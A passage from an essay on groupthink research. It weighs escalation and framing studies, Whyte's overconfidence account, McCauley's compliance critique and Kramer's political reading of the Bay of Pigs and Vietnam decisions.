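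Whyte argued that people escalate even when they inherit a project, and he cited President Johnson, who expanded a war in Vietnam that his predecessors had begun. Rice objects that leaders often come to power promising to fix an inherited problem, and that they become responsible for it with their first new investment. Whyte also argued that self-justification should be weaker in groups, because members share the blame for a bad decision. If so, self-justification cannot easily explain why groups escalate more than individuals. But Whyte's result fits a rival explanation as well as his own. Rice points to Max Bazerman and colleagues, who argued in 1984 that sharing the blame makes members more willing to take risks.

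Later evidence supports prospect theory's explanation of escalation more than it supports a special effect of groups. In *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, Morgan and Hansen (2006) removed differences in framing between experimental conditions and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better than self-justification did. In *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations*, Smith, Tindale and Steiner compared individuals with groups and varied whether participants had to justify their decision to a superior. According to Rice, groups took past losses into account just as individuals did.

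Seibert and Goltz (2001), in *Comparison of Allocations by Individuals and Interacting Groups*, did find a difference when they asked individuals and groups of three to make a series of funding decisions in a business case. The groups put more into the failing course of action, but only after repeated decisions. Seibert and Goltz inferred that processes unique to groups were responsible. A simpler possibility is that individuals were evenly divided at first and came to favour further investment as the losses grew. Majority rule would then amplify that preference in the groups, but only once it had emerged.

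### Do groups enlarge the effect of framing?

Framing experiments test Whyte's account more directly, because researchers describe the same outcomes as gains to some participants and as losses to others. The early results conflicted. In 1986 Margaret Neale and colleagues had participants answer several problems alone and then in groups, and found that framing affected the group answers less than the individual ones. In 1993 Paul Paese and colleagues found mixed results across four scenarios. In one, groups whose members had first seen the problem in the same frame showed a larger effect than individuals, at least in the gain frame. When members had first seen the opposite frame, the effect shrank.

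A 1987 experiment by Timothy McGuire, Sara Kiesler and Jane Siegel offers the best evidence that discussion can do more than confirm the majority's initial preference. Kerr and colleagues report that framing had a very weak effect on individuals but a strong one on groups that met face to face. Among the three-person groups that saw the problem framed as losses, eight began with two members favouring the sure option and one favouring the gamble, and six of these chose the gamble. When the problem was framed as gains, six groups began with only one member favouring the sure option, and five of them chose it. Majority rule would have produced the opposite decision in these eleven groups.

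McGuire and colleagues suggested that members find some arguments convincing as soon as they hear them, such as the argument for taking a chance to avoid a loss. This effect would be specific to groups, but it is nearly the reverse of what Janis described, because the minority persuaded the majority. The numbers were also very small, and the differences between the two frames were not statistically significant. The pattern largely disappeared when members communicated through a computer network, perhaps because the arguments were harder to make that way.

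Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, avoided one weakness of earlier studies by recruiting 34 existing groups of three from student clubs, laboratories and offices. The groups chose between two programmes for dealing with an outbreak of West Nile virus expected to infect 600 students. In the loss frame, one programme meant 400 students would become infected, while the other gave a one-third chance that nobody would and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The gain frame described the same outcomes by the number of students protected. In about half the groups, members had already made the decision alone, while the other groups first saw the problem together.

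| Who decided | Chose the gamble, loss frame | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Size of framing effect (Cramér's φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 80% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Groups | 82% | 56% | 0.27 |

The framing effect was significant for individuals but not for groups. Groups may still have been affected by framing, because a test with only 34 groups could easily miss a real effect, and Milch and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared groups and individuals directly. It also made no difference whether members had decided beforehand. Under a simple majority rule, an individual rate of 80 per cent would become about 90 per cent in groups of three. The observed group rate was lower, but there were too few groups to rule out a true rate of 90 per cent.

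The participants' written reasons provide a way to check their reference point separately from their choices. Individuals in the loss frame mentioned illness or death more than three times as often as those in the gain frame, so the wording had changed what they attended to. After people who had first decided alone met in groups, though, the frame no longer affected how often their reasons mentioned helping or saving people. Discussion may therefore weaken a frame as well as strengthen the preference it produces. But the participants wrote their reasons after choosing and may have tailored them to the choice. A stronger test would record how members saw the options before they decided.

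Prospect theory explains why a group facing losses might gamble, but much of that explanation applies equally to a person deciding alone. Whyte's 1993 result and the lone advocates in McGuire's groups suggest that deciding in a group sometimes has an effect of its own, but the framing studies as a whole do not show that it usually does.

### Confidence in place of cohesion

In the worked example, the curve of the value function can explain why the board would take a slightly bad bet at even odds, but not a terrible one. Without probability weighting, the board would refuse the gamble once the possible loss passed about 220. A group that makes a terrible bet has probably also misjudged its chances.

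Whyte (1998), in *Recasting Janis's Groupthink Model*, replaced cohesion as the main cause of groupthink with collective efficacy, a group's belief in its own ability. This belief is normally useful, but in his account it becomes dangerous when it far exceeds what the group can do.

Excessive confidence makes members less vigilant, so they search less carefully for alternatives and for flaws in their plan. It also makes them more willing to take risks. Whyte added that high efficacy may contribute to faults in how the organisation is set up and may lead members to see their options as losses. A plausible reason for the second effect is that confident groups set ambitious targets, against which an ordinary result looks like a loss. Together, these conditions produce a preference for risk and strong concurrence-seeking. Group polarization then helps lead members to settle on an option likely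 to fail.

Suppose the board's members believe that carrying on has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding any loss, when the true chance is 50 per cent. By the same formula, they would now accept a possible loss of up to about 390, although the true expected loss would be about 195, nearly twice the cost of stopping. But a board that only wanted to minimise its expected loss would make almost the same mistake, accepting a possible loss of up to 333. Most of the damage comes from misjudging the odds, and the special attitude to losses adds comparatively little, so in this example, at least, the 1998 account could work without prospect theory.

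Whyte's overconfidence account also differs from Turner and Pratkanis's, in which members avoid criticism because they fear for the group's image, not because they see little need for it. The experiment in which threatened groups could blame distracting music for failure does not clearly separate the two accounts, because telling the groups that the music would harm their performance may also have lowered their confidence. But overconfidence would not explain why threatened groups without that excuse did worse than unthreatened ones, unless the threat had somehow made them more confident.

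In *Groupthink and sports*, Koerber and Neck (2003) applied Whyte's model to the mass resignation of American baseball umpires in 1999. The umpires' contract barred them from striking, so their union announced that 57 of them would resign together to put pressure on the league. The league began hiring replacements, many umpires tried to withdraw their resignations, and 22 lost their jobs. Koerber and Neck concluded that the case supported the importance of high collective efficacy. Their conclusion is understandable, since the plan depended on the umpires' belief that the league could not manage without them. But here too the analysts knew that the case had ended badly, and if the league had given in, the same belief would have looked like a sound judgement of the union's strength.

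Some teams in Choi and Kim's survey felt invulnerable and performed well. Whyte could reply that their confidence was justified, but testing this reply would require a measure of ability that does not depend on that performance. Researchers could use each team's record on similar tasks or test its members' skills beforehand. They could also give equally able groups false feedback to make some more confident than others, and compare how carefully each group examined its options.

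Kevin Tasa and Whyte directly studied the link between collective efficacy and vigilance in 2005. They found an inverted U, in which groups with moderate collective efficacy were the most vigilant and groups with less or more confidence were less vigilant. This result fits Whyte's theory better than it fits a simple rule that confidence is harmful, and it might help explain why studies that look for a straight-line relationship disagree. It does not show that the most confident groups were overconfident, since a very able group may need less vigilance.

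In 2010, Jack Goncalo, Evan Polman and Christina Maslach came closer to separating confidence from ability by looking at when confidence arose. In two studies that followed student project teams over time, teams that were highly confident early on had less conflict about how to organise their work and later performed worse. High confidence is more likely to be unearned in a new team, which has little record to base it on. Because the researchers measured confidence before the final result, hindsight cannot explain the association, though the teams may have differed in other ways. The harm came through too little early argument about who should do what, which does not require a choice between losses or a preference for risk.

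## Compliance, private belief and politics in Janis's historical cases

Whyte's overconfident groups fail because their members believe in a bad plan. Janis mostly described presidential advisers the same way, but an adviser can stop objecting without changing his mind. Clark McCauley, a psychologist at Bryn Mawr College, based a critique on this difference in *The Nature of Social Influence in Groupthink* (1989). He used two terms from Herbert Kelman's work on attitude change in the 1950s, internalization, which means privately accepting the group's view, and compliance, which means agreeing in public without accepting it privately.

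Cohesion could produce either private agreement or outward compliance. A member who is unsure about a plan may take the agreement of colleagues he respects as evidence that it is sound, while one who is sure the plan is bad may keep quiet to stay in the group.

### Eight decisions

McCauley searched Janis's case histories for signs of compliance and for eight antecedents of groupthink. He counted the Cuban missile crisis as two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first quickly agreed that a tough military response to the Soviet missiles was needed, and McCauley classed that as groupthink. They then carefully compared the possible responses and chose a naval blockade, which was Janis's model of a good decision.

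| Decision | Groupthink? | Antecedents present, of the six that varied | Influence on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | Yes | 1 | Internalization |
| North Korea | Yes | 3 | Internalization |
| Bay of Pigs | Yes | 3 | Compliance |
| Missile crisis: respond with force | Yes | 4 | Internalization |
| Vietnam | Yes | 4 | Compliance |
| Watergate | Yes | 6 | Internalization |
| Missile crisis: choose a blockade | No | 3 | No compliance found |
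| Marshall Plan | No | 2 | No compliance found |

The other two antecedents, cohesion and external threat, were high in all eight decisions, so they cannot explain why some went wrong and others did not. Cohesion could still be necessary for groupthink, as Janis claimed, because no case lacked it.

The six antecedents that varied do little better at distinguishing groupthink decisions from good ones. Aldag and Fuller report that these antecedents were present 21 times and absent 15 times across the six groupthink decisions, and present five times and absent seven times across the two good decisions. Without Watergate, the groupthink count is 15 present and 15 absent. Watergate is also a poor test because, as Esser notes, Janis had inferred two of his antecedents (a shared ideology and high stress from outside threats) from that case. McCauley found that the best predictors were insulation,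 homogeneity and a leader who promotes a preferred solution. The result for leaders agrees with the laboratory findings, but two good decisions are too few for a firm comparison.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, complied with the Bay of Pigs plan although he disagreed with it. On 5 April 1961, twelve days before the landing, he sent Kennedy a memorandum opposing it, but said little against it in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told him to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind.

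McCauley's count of two compliance cases out of six may be too low. Esser treats the other four as internalization, but a later reader cannot tell a member who was persuaded from one who had doubts but neither voiced them nor wrote them down. The count could also be too high, because people who took part in a fiasco have good reason to remember having had doubts. This objection does not apply to Schlesinger's doubts, which he wrote down before the Bay of Pigs landing.

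Experimenters can ask group members what they privately think. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution, but Esser reports that their members expressed less private agreement with it. So compliance under a forceful leader does happen, even if former advisers sometimes invent it. It may not even require pressure, since Paul 't Hart's study of the Iran–Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, described "anticipatory compliance", in which advisers went along with what they assumed Reagan wanted.

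In 1998 McCauley argued that Janis had drawn selectively on early experiments in group dynamics. Turner and Pratkanis describe McCauley's article as an alternative explanation of groupthink based on conformity pressures. McCauley also shifted attention from how cohesive a group is to the source of its cohesion, and re-examined Janis's prediction that groups held together by personal attraction make the worst decisions. The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and, according to Esser, found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Their data suggested that cohesion may be harmful when it is based on liking and the group is large. Hogg and Hains, by contrast, thought that friendship might protect a group.

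### Which remedy for which kind of agreement

Suppose the university committee holds a secret ballot on closing the language laboratory. If three of the seven members have doubts, and each has kept quiet because they think nobody else shares them, the ballot will correct that belief. As Aldag notes, Richard Schanck wrote about this mistake, called pluralistic ignorance, in the early 1930s. But if all seven sincerely believe that the closure will save twice what it really will, they will all vote in favour, and the result will make them even surer. They need someone who has seen the accounts to correct their estimate.

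An outside expert adds little when members already know the objections but are afraid to raise them. Kennedy polled his advisers on the Cuban plan by going round the table at a meeting on 4 April. Each man had to answer aloud in front of the president and the plan's sponsors, so his answer could have reflected either belief or compliance.

### Kramer's political explanation

McCauley still looked for the cause of bad decisions inside the group. Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist at Stanford, thought the presidents' political fears were much of the cause in both of McCauley's compliance cases. Janis had written before most of the government record was open, but Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, could use declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs. The record by then included the State Department's published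 documents on Cuba, Johnson's telephone recordings and a 1995 memoir by Robert McNamara, secretary of defense to both presidents.

Kramer concluded that the members' wish to keep their group together was a less prominent cause than Janis had argued. Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and especially wanted to avoid unacceptable political losses and damage to their reputations. This resembles Whyte's account, in which people gamble to escape a loss, except that here the loss is political. Kramer accepted that both decisions may have been seriously flawed, but attributed the flaws to political psychology rather than social psychology.

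The record on the Bay of Pigs offers a good deal of support for a political explanation. Eisenhower had approved the programme to train Cuban exiles in March 1960, and that autumn Kennedy campaigned on the charge that the Republicans had done too little about Castro. Cancelling the operation would have exposed him to the same charge, with more than a thousand disappointed exiles free to repeat it. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, called the question of what to do with the exiles the "disposal problem".

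Kennedy's changes to the plan also fit. The CIA had first proposed a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where a defeated force could take refuge. Kennedy thought it too conspicuous, so the planners moved it to the Bay of Pigs, about eighty miles from those mountains across swampy country. On the eve of the landing he called off a second air strike because the first had embarrassed the United States at the United Nations. These changes were meant to make the American role easier to deny, but they also made the landing more likely to fail.

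Some of the most direct evidence comes from Schlesinger, who is also one of Janis's best witnesses. Five days after his memorandum against the landing, he sent Kennedy another on how to handle it politically. He called the president's character and reputation one of the country's greatest resources, and advised that if anyone had to lie about the operation, subordinate officials should do it.

Johnson's recordings show a similar concern over Vietnam. In May 1964 he suggested to Senator Richard Russell that Congress would impeach a president who pulled out. The same day he told McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, that he did not think the war was worth fighting and did not think the country could get out. These remarks don't seem to fit the illusion of invulnerability that Janis listed as a symptom of groupthink.

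In July 1965 Johnson raised the number of American troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. He rejected McNamara's recommendation to call up the reserves, and he announced the increase quietly at a midday press conference. Congress was finishing work on his Medicare and voting rights bills, and a national debate about the war could have endangered them.

Johnson also heard dissent. At a long meeting that month, George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for cutting American losses. Johnson questioned him and asked whether other countries would then call the United States a paper tiger. Janis considered Ball's dissent harmless because his colleagues knew he would stay loyal. The notes of the meeting suggest instead that Johnson understood the argument but thought the consequences of accepting it would be too serious.

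Janis's chapter on the Bay of Pigs already lists political calculation and fear for one's reputation among the reasons insiders gave for the failure. He found the list incomplete because it did not explain why such able people had accepted such poor assumptions. Kramer's evidence gives the political reasons more weight, but it does not fully explain this either. A president who fears political losses has a strong reason to find out whether an invasion will work, since a failed invasion is a very large political loss.

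### Evidence for group dynamics

In 1979 the political psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of faulty memory by analysing public statements that key decision-makers had made at the time. He compared three of Janis's groupthink cases (North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) with the two decisions Janis considered good. As Janis would predict, leaders in the groupthink cases discussed the issues in simpler terms and referred more positively to the United States and its allies. Janis's symptom of stereotyping implies that they would also refer more negatively to the Communist states, but they did not. Tetlock thought public statements might not be sensitive enough to detect such stereotyping, and judged that his findings "converge impressively" with Janis's.

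Leaders make public statements to persuade people. A president trying to win support for an invasion or a war will probably speak more simply and more patriotically than one explaining an aid programme, whatever happened in the meetings. Tetlock's two positive findings therefore fit Kramer's account about as well as Janis's.

A second study, by Tetlock and four colleagues in 1992, is better evidence. It covered Janis's seven original cases and three others he had suggested as candidates. For each case, raters took the point of view of the historians and other writers who had described it and did a Q-sort, which means sorting a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the group. Tetlock and colleagues then compared the results with ideal profiles of groupthink, of other kinds of poor decision-making and of vigilant decision-making.

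According to Esser, all seven of Janis's original classifications held up. Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany, also matched the groupthink profile. But the military missions to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the American hostages in Iran in 1980 did not. The Iranian mission failed disastrously, so if the raters had simply inferred bad processes from bad outcomes, they should have found groupthink there too.

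Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the links in Janis's causal chain. Faults in the group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking to the symptoms of groupthink, and the symptoms to defective decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking, so the researchers suggested leaving them out of the model. This would keep the middle of Janis's theory but drop cohesion, the antecedent he called necessary. The estimates are fragile because several accounts of one decision are not independent cases, and the accounts may have been influenced by Janis's interpretation. They were also written without some of the documents that Kramer used.

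Studies of larger samples also suggest that procedures matter. In 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises and found that decisions with more process defects had worse outcomes for American interests. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reports that Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow's 2002 study of 33 international decisions also supported the importance of structural faults. Neither finding depends on advisers being close-knit, and a president with political motives could cause the faults himself, for example by keeping critics out of the room.

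Bertram Raven, who had questioned the cohesion of Nixon's aides in 1974, offered a different account of group pressure in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998). He suggested that both Kennedy's and Nixon's advisers developed a "runaway norm", under which members did not merely agree but tried to outdo one another in extreme and unrestrained action against an enemy. Under such a norm, each proposal raises the standard of toughness for the next. Raven also warned that such a group can succeed. Nixon's nearly did, and if the cover-up had worked, nobody would have studied it as a fiasco.

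The idea of a runaway norm fits Watergate better than the Bay of Pigs. Such a norm should have made the invasion plan steadily bolder, but Kennedy kept making it smaller and quieter. The idea may still help explain the behavior of his advisers, who did not want to look soft on Castro in front of one another. Raven's and Kramer's explanations overlap here, because looking soft could damage an adviser's standing in the group as well as his political reputation.

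### Politics and group pressure together

According to Turner and Pratkanis, Kramer suggests that the motive to keep political power may itself produce groupthink. This is a milder claim than Kramer's conclusion that the fault was political rather than social, and the evidence supports it better. Evidence that a president had political motives does not show that his advisers were free of group pressure. Those motives may explain what he wanted, and group pressure could still explain why nobody made him face the consequences.

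Kennedy wanted Castro gone and the American role hidden. Those aims conflicted, because each cut he made for secrecy weakened the landing. An adviser could have told him so without questioning his politics. Schlesinger later wrote that Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if one senior adviser had opposed it, but that is a guess and hard to test. Senator William Fulbright did speak against the plan at the meeting on 4 April, and Kennedy went ahead, but Fulbright was a visitor and not one of his advisers.

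Documents released later complicate both Janis's and Kramer's accounts. A CIA history released in 2005 quotes a November 1960 memorandum in which the agency's planners judged that a landing of this kind was unachievable without the Pentagon's direct participation. Apparently nobody told Kennedy. Dulles's papers, which a historian described in 1984, suggest that the agency expected Kennedy to send in American forces once the landing was in trouble. If so, some of the silence came from an organisation withholding bad news to get its operation approved, rather than from internalization or compliance with the group.

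For Vietnam, later archival work mostly supports Kramer. In *Choosing War* (1999), the historian Fredrik Logevall used archives in several countries to argue that Johnson had real alternatives in 1964 and 1965 but chose to escalate, largely to protect credibility, including his own and his party's. But Logevall also describes Johnson as disliking dissent and wanting consensus around him, so group pressure may also have played a part.

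Vice President Hubert Humphrey's experience shows how political calculation and compliance could work together. In February 1965 Humphrey sent Johnson a memorandum arguing that, after the landslide of 1964, this was the year in which the administration could leave Vietnam at the least political risk. Johnson responded by shutting him out of discussions of the war for about a year. Fear of political loss may have driven Johnson's decision on the war, as Kramer says, but advisers could have debated how large that loss would be. By punishing Humphrey for raising the question, Johnson protected his own political judgement from the scrutiny it needed. Other advisers could see what had happened to Humphrey, and compliance was the safe response. This compliance depended more on a powerful leader than on a close-knit group.

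Some historians still value Janis's theory, and Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls it probably the most relevant to diplomatic history. But the choice between Janis's account and Kramer's depends heavily on who is giving evidence. McNamara wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had failed to debate the most basic questions about Vietnam, which may well be true, but it also spreads the blame across a group. A former aide who stresses the president's political fears shifts the blame to the president, and one who recalls doubts he kept to himself is claiming to have been right all along.

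Records made before the outcome are safer evidence because the people making them did not yet know how events would turn out, although these records also had an audience. Schlesinger was writing to a president he admired, and Johnson knew that he was recording his own calls. This evidence supports Kramer's case more strongly for Vietnam, where Johnson heard the objections and escalated anyway, than for the Bay of Pigs, where Kennedy's political aims gave him good reason to want objections, but his advisers did not press them.
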